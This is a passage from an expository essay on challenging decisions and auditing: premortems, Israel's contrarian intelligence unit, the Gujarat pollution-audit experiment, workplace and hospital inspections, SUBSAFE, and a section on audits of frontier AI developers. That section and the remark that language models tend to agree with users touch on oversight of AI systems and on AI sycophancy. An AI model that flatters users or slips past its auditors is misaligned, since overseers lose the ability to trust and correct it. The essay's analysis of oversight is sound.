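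In a premortem, everyone has to supply a reason for the plan's failure, so no critic needs to be appointed and nobody has to be the first to sound disloyal. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* that premortems reduced people's confidence in a plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Reduced confidence is useful only if the plan is bad, and their result does not show whether people got better at telling bad plans from good ones. A premortem also relies on what the team already knows, so it is a poor way to find dangers that only outsiders can see.

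### Israel's contrarian unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that Israeli leaders had clung to the belief that Egypt would not start a war it couldn't win. On its recommendation, the army set up a unit in military intelligence to challenge prevailing assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

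On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the unit had warned four times that month. He sent notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated his argument the next day at a debate in front of the head of military intelligence. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

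This account comes from a television report that quoted a letter the officer wrote eight weeks after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in having been right. But he gave dates and said the notes had gone to all the main decision-makers, many of whom could have contradicted him. The passages quoted from his letter predict a confrontation soon but give no date, place or method.

There is less evidence about how people received the warnings. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, claims that senior officials ignored both notes and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. Bar's *7 October* (2024) similarly describes a unit that had lost officers and whose commander held a lower rank than before. The unit was also arguing against the mistaken beliefs behind the failure, which, according to the Hoover Institution,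 elected and unelected officials alike had held, some of them for more than a decade.

Israel also had authentic dissenters. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email to senior officers from a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, possibly the same person, who said that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". He was not persuaded even though the sergeant was sincere, and the sergeant's rank may have been part of the reason. Deference to expertise is meant to reduce that problem.

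### Having to answer the challenge

A unit that has to disagree is easy to ignore, even if its work is good. Suppose it argues against the consensus 40 times a year, and the consensus is wrong twice. An official who throws every paper away will be right 38 times and will come to see the papers as a waste of time, much like a nurse who skips checks and never sees any harm. If a colleague objects only when they have real doubts, and does so eight times that year, including both times the consensus is wrong, one objection in four is correct. People therefore have more reason to take notice when that colleague objects, whereas they have to judge the unit's papers entirely by their arguments.

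Officials who must answer a critic's arguments have to examine them. But the reply "It sounds imaginary to me" would have met that requirement, so the rule has to specify what an answer must contain. It might require the decision-maker to respond to the critic's main claim, give the evidence against it, and describe what they would expect to see if the critic were right.

The Cipher Brief reports that Israel's signals intelligence unit had reduced its coverage of Gaza and stopped collecting on nights and weekends. The attack came early on a Saturday. A commander who had to list the signs of a coming attack, and say who was looking for them, might have noticed that some of the monitoring had stopped. The response might still have been too small. Fabian reports in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* that the military identified at least five unusual signs the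 night before the attack, but no officer concluded that anything was imminent. The military's investigators thought that senior officers with the full picture might have raised the alert for a limited attack, but not for a war.

The US State Department has a *dissent channel* through which staff can send objections to senior officials, and its rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state read the cable and replied, but Kabul fell on 15 August. A duty to reply can ensure that a decision-maker considers a warning, but not that the decision is good or that there is enough time to act.

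### Giving the role to a language model

Researchers have begun to use large language models as devil's advocates. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied groups that received a recommendation from a separate AI system. They built four versions of the devil's advocate. Each challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority view, and either interacted with the group or did not. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel much harder.

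*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which a member sends an objection privately to a language model and the model presents it to the group without revealing whose it is. This could protect a junior employee who has real doubts. But if Nemeth is right that people think harder when they face someone who believes the objection, hiding that person may lose some of the benefit.

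A language model can produce objections at any hour and has no career to protect. It can also produce 30 in a minute, and a team that has to answer them all will soon stop reading them. Someone has to choose the few that could change the decision. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so whoever asks for a critique should avoid revealing which answer they favour.

### A procedure for challenging a decision

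The first step is to find out who doubts the plan. Before any discussion, each team member can privately write down which option they prefer and how sure they are. The leader can then ask someone with doubts to make their own case. It is better not to call this playing devil's advocate, because in Nemeth's second experiment that label removed the benefit even when everyone knew the critic was sincere. Choosing a real doubter has the best experimental support of any step here, although most of the evidence comes from short laboratory sessions.

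If nobody doubts the plan, the team can look for a critic elsewhere or give a member enough time to build a serious case against it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz asked Nemeth about an investment firm called Finchwood Capital. Before the firm buys a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent when nobody actually disagrees. She gives no figures on whether the firm's investments have done better as a result.

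The critic also needs time and access to the original data, including cases that the plan's supporters left out. The evidence for this is indirect. In Schulz-Hardt's experiments, groups failed when their members did not pool what they knew, and groups that disagreed talked for longer and shared more information. But none of these experiments compared critics who had full access with critics who saw only a summary.

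The decision-maker should then reply in writing before the organisation commits itself, addressing no more than three main objections, stating what evidence would change the decision, and naming someone to look for it. The case for this step comes from failures such as Israel's, not from experiments. The pilots whom Mosier and Skitka told to expect questions about their performance did no better than the others, so having to reply may not make people think harder unless someone reads the replies and can send back weak ones.

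The last step is to record each objection, the reply, any change to the plan and how the decision turned out. Without these records, an organisation cannot tell whether its critics are useful. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* concludes that American intelligence agencies promoted formal methods of challenging analysis but made little effort to assess them. Requiring such methods doesn't ensure that people use them, either. One in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one agency never used them.

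If 30 challenges in a row have changed nothing, the long-run share of challenges that change a plan is unlikely to be above about 10 per cent. This may be because the plans are excellent, the critics are weak, or the decision-makers aren't listening. To find out which, the organisation can disguise an old plan that failed as a new proposal, then see whether the critic finds the flaw and whether the decision-makers change the plan.

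## Bringing in external auditors

Reviewers and appointed critics usually answer to the same managers as the people they check. External auditors don't, but most answer to a client, usually the organisation they are examining. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract. The best evidence on how much this matters, and how to correct it, comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in western India.

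### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up an audit system because government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. Plants in one highly polluting category had to hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, for about a day each time, to measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The firm reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and cut off water and electricity to a plant that did not file a report.

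Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues before their study that the pollution audit system produced unreliable information (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some said they could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory look because it thought they were inaccurate. Factory owners had asked the court to scrap the system because the regulator did nothing with the reports.

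The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor's flat fee of 45,000 rupees came from a central pool, not from the plant. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They returned unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

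The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also took backcheck readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results.

### What the backchecks exposed

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but backchecks found only 56 per cent within it, so the auditors had falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least notice. For airborne dust, 73 per cent of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck figures.

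The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent but did not end them, since 39 per cent of the auditors' dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

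The treated plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. For one common measure of waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams a litre, more than the legal limit of 30, which suggests how dirty the worst plants were. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The size of the fall depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the high readings were real.

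The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because more honest audits put them at risk of severe penalties, which the regulator rarely imposed on moderate polluters. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

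The researchers tested the changes as a single package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Two comparisons give some clues, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. At the control plants, auditors who had recently had a plant backchecked became more accurate. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant that can still choose its auditor will prefer a lenient one, and an auditor who is paid more but never backchecked can keep the money without reporting accurately. A company that copies only the backchecks may therefore not get the full effect.

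The researchers tentatively estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, a figure that depends mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. They followed the system for only two years and warn that over a longer period the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors.

### How much backchecking deters cheating

If each reading independently has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one of *n* false readings gets one is

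1 − 0.8ⁿ.

An auditor who falsifies five readings therefore has a 67 per cent chance that someone will check at least one of them. For ten readings, the chance is 89 per cent. A fairly small sample is likely to include a false reading from an auditor who cheats habitually, but not from one who falsifies a single reading for a favoured client.

This holds only if each reading is selected for checking independently. A backchecker who has travelled to a plant will usually measure several pollutants while there. If the organisers select whole visits instead of single readings, there is only a 20 per cent chance that any of five false readings from one visit will be checked, compared with 67 per cent if the five come from separate visits.

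A backcheck also doesn't always expose a false reading, because pollution varies from day to day. A plant that was over the limit when the auditor came might be under it ten days later. If a backcheck exposes a false reading only half the time, the chance of exposure falls to 41 per cent for five false readings and 65 per cent for ten.

The penalty matters as well. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than not measuring at all, while the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. An auditor who invented every reading would therefore have saved more than they lost in pay, even if the backcheckers always caught them. The bonus can't have been the only thing keeping auditors honest, and the researchers suggest that auditors also feared losing their certificates and future work. An auditor who saves 26,000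 rupees by inventing an audit, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, must expect to lose at least 130,000 rupees (26,000/0.2) if caught, or nearly three audit fees, to be deterred. This figure is rough, because costs differed between plants and an auditor who takes the samples anyway saves nothing by changing the results.

### Whether improvement lasts after the auditor leaves

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that the inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries a year and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found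 some evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. They counted injuries from compensation claims rather than firms' injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which would have made the inspected firms look more dangerous.

The title slightly overstates what the study shows. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms the agency had drawn. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate.

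The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that did hold a proper lottery, among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that serious injuries at inspected workplaces fell 4 per cent in the year of the inspection and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated a 9 per cent fall over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries per inspection.

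About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within three years anyway, which hides part of the effect. The lower estimate does not correct for this, which may explain some of the difference between the two. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost it between $1,400 and $4,300, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

Hospital inspections seem to have a much briefer effect. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined visits by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. The study used the records of patients at 1,984 hospitals who were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 per cent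 died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death in every 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

*Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account from Harvard Medical School, reports that the improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left. It also had little to do with what the inspectors were looking at; infection rates, for instance, did not change. The researchers suspect a Hawthorne effect, but they did not directly observe what staff did differently.

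Comparing neighbouring weeks cannot detect gains that build up over years, or the effect of standards that hospitals maintain all year because an inspector might come. But it does show that the extra lives saved in the inspection week were not the start of a permanent improvement.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a workplace inspector can make an employer change something physical, such as fitting a guard to a saw, which stays in place after the inspector leaves, while a doctor's extra attention does not last. An earlier systematic review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, fits this explanation because it concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term. However, the reviewers rated their evidence as low or very low in quality, and none of the studies of inspections described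 here recorded which changes prevented the harm. If the explanation is right, organisations should respond to audit findings with remedies from the top of the action hierarchy where they can, such as changes to equipment, rather than with reminders to staff.

### The case that audits are rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had become largely a ritual. It had spread from company accounts into hospitals, schools and universities, where outsiders could rarely judge the work directly. Auditors instead examined managers' systems for controlling the work, and organisations learned to produce records that could be audited. Such audits reassure the public whether or not anything has improved, and when they miss a scandal, the usual response is to demand more of them.

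*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) makes a similar complaint about safety audits. The corrective actions it examined dealt mostly with paperwork and management systems, and much less with the hazards themselves. *Safety clutter* (Rae and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedures, forms and meetings that accumulate in the name of safety without making the work any safer. An audit can add to them, because the easiest way to close a finding is to write another procedure. Few managers will volunteer to remove a procedure, in case an accident follows.

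The old system in Gujarat was almost a pure example of the ritual auditing Power described. Auditors filed standard reports on time, the regulator received them, and the figures bore little relation to the water coming out of the pipe. Yet many of the same firms, making the same visits and filling in the same forms, reported far more truthfully once the researchers changed who hired them and who checked their work.

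The critics' case is stronger for hospital accreditation, because it relies more on documents and management systems. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compares hospitals over time and finds no significant gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may even have risen, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A review of many countries, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, is more favourable, with 15 of the 24 studies of patients' outcomes reporting a benefit and five reporting none. But some of those studies compared hospitals that met the accreditation standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Well-run hospitals may have both tidier records and fewer deaths, even if keeping tidy records does not itself prevent deaths.

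The successful experiments tested audits of physical conditions, while the critics object to audits of paperwork. The backcheckers in Gujarat measured pollution, and the safety inspectors went to the workplace. None of these researchers compared the two kinds of audit at the same sites, so the critics' main claim is still largely untested. Their evidence covers what auditors ask for, but accident rates would be needed to show whether meeting those requests reduces accidents. Paperwork is sometimes worth examining, because a gap in a maintenance log may be the first sign that nobody has done the maintenance.

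Managers can fairly easily apply the critics' argument to their own audits by counting how many findings from the last three led to a change in what someone does or in the equipment they use. If nearly all the findings led only to a new form or a revised policy, the auditors are probably not looking at the work itself.

### Choices in designing an audit

An organisation can give up choosing its auditor but still pay for the audit. In Gujarat the plants no longer did either. A regulator could instead charge each company a fee and pick the auditor itself. This would be a large change in most industries, because in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They cite research on credit ratings which found that agencies paid by a bond's issuer were more generous, compared with an agency paid by investors, when they had more business at stake.

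Assigning an auditor at random each year suits audits that take a day and require only a sampling kit. It would be wasteful in financial auditing, where an auditor may need months to understand a client's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there. Large organisations can make a similar change internally. A hospital group's head office, for example, could send auditors from one hospital to another, so that ward managers don't choose who inspects their wards.

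Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Only the backchecks were unannounced. Even unannounced checks have limits, because word spreads soon after the inspectors arrive. Records from ordinary days, such as the Bedford jet's flight data, are the best solution where they exist.

An agreement on access should cover past records as well as site visits, and it should let the auditor talk to staff without their managers present. If the organisation refuses a request, the auditor should say so in the report. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a clean result came from a full audit or a restricted one.

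Auditors can do better than choosing what to examine at random. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. But an organisation that targets every inspection loses its unbiased measure of conditions across all sites, and managers of sites that the model rates as safe learn that no inspector will come. Keeping some visits random, perhaps a fifth, would preserve both the measure and the threat of inspection.

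Auditors should also look for what is missing from the sample. In an average year of the Gujarat experiment, about three in ten plants in each group filed no audit. Some had closed or were not really eligible, but the researchers suspected that the most polluting plants were avoiding audits.

Publishing an audit in full lets customers and independent experts question it. But publication can also reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak, and managers who expect it may tell the auditor less. A reasonable compromise is to send the full report to an authority that can act on it and publish a summary. Someone other than the audited organisation should decide what the summary leaves out.

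Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. The moderate polluters in Gujarat had little reason to clean up when the regulator rarely punished them. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2013 and found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they come with citations and penalties. An internal auditor can't usually fine anyone, but the organisation can give each serious finding an owner and a deadline and have the auditor return to see whether the problem is still there.

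### Audits of AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as *frontier developers*, have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may examine. During 2026, researchers, lawmakers and the companies themselves proposed or promised stricter arrangements, but little of this is in operation yet.

Miles Brundage and colleagues set out the most thorough proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define four AI Assurance Levels, from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4, so that readers can tell how far to rely on an audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the upper levels. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would spend months or longer on the audit, with deep access to the company's systems and its safety and security arrangements. They could also interview staff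 about how procedures work in practice, which is the part most likely to reveal a gap. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to go further and test whether staff understand the work AI does for them.

External auditing of AI companies is currently more limited. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, as Power would expect. Outside evaluators also test some models, and the AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary checklist, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for their independence and access. The checklist covers access to the AI system, data and documents, but it doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the system.

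Illinois has gone further than any other American state. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, probably only a handful of companies at present. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), developers will publish redacted summaries, and the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation.

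The Act has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, in which plants hired their own auditors. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that developers must retain the auditors themselves. Because there are so few companies to audit, an audit firm that lost one client could lose a large part of its business. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements, and the alternatives to them, in an appendix.

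A second problem is the standard that auditors apply. Gujarat's auditors compared pollution readings with legal limits, but auditors in Illinois will test whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, but leaves the company to set the thresholds. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A company could also pass every audit while loosening its framework a little each year, as NASA did with its limits on O-ring damage.

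TechNet, a technology industry group, objected for a related reason. Its representative told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the job, and later amendments clarified who may carry out an audit and what it should include. TechNet's point still matters for backchecks, which work best when two competent people measuring the same thing should get the same answer. Chemists testing the same water sample should agree, but AI experts may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

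The penalty may also be too small. For the smallest company that the Act covers in full, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. If the state discovered, hypothetically, one violation in five, the expected penalty per violation would be $600,000. A company that stood to lose more than that by delaying a new model would need some other reason to comply, such as its reputation. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenAI endorsed the Act as one of the strongest laws of its kind, and that Anthropic also supported it. Failing an audit under a law they had supported would be awkward for both companies.

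At the federal level, AI companies have only promised to bring in external auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

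Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to use *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

| Arrangement | Status in early October 2026 | What backs it |
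|---|---|---|
| Annual audits in Illinois | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | Promised | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised | Reputation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Operating, voluntary | Loss of the certificate |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposed by researchers | Nothing yet |

Embedding evaluators with developers could stop care from lapsing between inspections, but it could also make the evaluators less impartial. If hospital staff take more care only while inspectors are in the building, keeping the inspectors there might sustain the effect, although people also get used to an observer. But evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may come to see things as the developers do. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to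 stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators and having an outside body employ them would reduce this risk.

Working inside a company helps auditors get access to models that the public never sees. Bodkin and colleagues note that some recent serious incidents involved unreleased models that companies were using internally. An auditor who arrives only just before a product launch would come too late for those. The Illinois Act requires frameworks to cover the catastrophic risks of internal use, so auditors under the Act will have grounds to ask about it.

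Nobody will be able to test these audits the way Levine and his colleagues tested safety inspections. They needed hundreds of firms, and thousands of workplaces in the federal study, to detect a fall in injuries, even though injuries are common. There are only a few frontier developers, and the disasters these audits are meant to prevent are, with luck, too rare to count. Evidence of whether the audits work will have to come from checking the auditors. A second team could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests and interviews, starting with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the company ran a safety test before launch and whether the results match what it published. Illinois could do this from the start, since there will be only a handful of audits a year.

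## How high-reliability organisations combine these safeguards

Some organisations run dangerous operations for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations* (HROs). HROs combine required reviews, open disagreement and audits, and also work hard to keep staff alert. It is less clear whether these practices explain their good records, or whether other organisations would benefit from copying them.

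### Carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to fail much less often than expected. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they started with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

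Aircraft carriers were the most puzzling case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed that air traffic control and electrical utilities relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier had a young and largely inexperienced crew. Half of its officers left every year, and it had to rebuild its working routines from scratch about every 18 months. Yet its crew launched and landed aircraft about once a minute with very few accidents. The Navy could not have achieved this just by finding unusually careful people and keeping them.

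The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this kind of research into five principles. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer for hospitals from a US government agency, explains each one. The examples in the last column come from the field studies and ordinary carrier practice.

| Principle | What it means | An observed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treating small faults and near misses as warnings | Carrier crews walk the flight deck in a line, looking for loose objects that could wreck an engine |
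| Reluctance to simplify | Looking beyond the first explanation | Departments at Diablo Canyon with different views of the plant argue over planned work before it starts |
| Sensitivity to operations | Knowing what is happening across the whole operation | When traffic is heavy, air traffic controllers stand behind a busy colleague and watch the screen too |
| Commitment to resilience | Being ready to recover from failures | Carrier pilots go to full power as they touch down, so they can take off again if they miss the wires that stop the aircraft |
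| Deference to expertise | Letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | The most junior sailor on deck can call off a landing |

Most of these practices combine a structural safeguard with individual vigilance. The deck walk is scheduled, so it happens even when nobody is worried, but people still have to look for loose bolts. A rule lets the junior sailor stop a landing, but the sailor has to notice that something is wrong. The controllers who watch a colleague's screen rely most on vigilance, since they step in when they see the colleague is busy.

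Aircraft carriers also have required reviews. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear (the wires that stop a landing aircraft), and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees their work.

How managers react to reported mistakes affects whether people keep reporting them. Weick and Sutcliffe recount that a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. The crew sent planes already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony. If the commander had punished the sailor for the delay, the next person to lose a tool might have said nothing.

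### The loss of the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows in more detail how an organisation can combine these safeguards. The fullest account here is the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress after the Columbia disaster. Sullivan's office set the programme's technical requirements, so he had an interest in presenting it well, but he also described a period when it had gone wrong.

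On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but it believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that spray then short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

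The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If the tested joints were typical, more than 400 of all the joints were probably substandard, and even allowing for the small sample, the number was unlikely to be below about 270. The shipyard had enough data to know that the problem was serious, but the submarine went back to sea with most of the remaining joints not tested by ultrasound.

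### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme's only purpose is to make sure that submarines keep water out and can recover if they flood. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the programme, says it covers every system that is exposed to seawater or critical to recovery from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

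A submarine must be certified in design, materials, fabrication and testing. For each area, the Navy requires what it calls *objective quality evidence*, such as weld records, test results and a signed statement from the worker that the job met the requirements. Without that evidence the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. An independent reviewer checks the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine.

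Under this rule, the people who want to sail must show that the submarine is safe. A missing weld record is enough to hold up certification, even if nobody has found a bad weld.

Certification has to continue after the submarine enters service. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must follow *re-entry control*, a procedure that identifies the work and the standards it must meet, and requires signatures from the people who authorise, perform and certify it. The Navy also schedules inspections of critical equipment and tracks whether any are overdue. These requirements address the common mistake of checking something thoroughly when it is new and then assuming that it stays sound.

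### Who audits and who can refuse

SUBSAFE has two main kinds of audit. In a *certification audit*, auditors examine a planned sample of the work on a submarine before it goes to sea, including some of the installed equipment. In a *functional audit*, they visit an organisation that does SUBSAFE work, examine its procedures and practices, and watch work in progress, which the auditors of the Bedford jet's operator did not do. Shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters all receive functional audits.

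Contractors and shipyards must also audit themselves. Rear Admiral Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, describes three layers of checking: by the organisation that does the work, by a local government overseer and by headquarters. Each layer might rely on the others, which could encourage the social shirking that Sagan warned about. But their tasks differ somewhat. For example, the local overseer inspects and watches the work, while headquarters reviews documents and runs audits.

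Headquarters splits authority between three offices:

| Office | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and delivery of a submarine that meets the requirements |
| Technical authority | Setting technical standards and deciding whether to allow exceptions |
| Submarine safety and quality assurance office | Running the programme and auditing compliance |

When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official must also confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissenting opinions. A second review follows the sea trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

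The programme manager, who is under pressure to deliver on time, cannot relax a standard. That authority belongs to an engineer who does not run the schedule. This arrangement also gives dissent more force than it had in Israel's contrarian unit, whose head could send warnings but not stop anything.

### Slippage inside SUBSAFE

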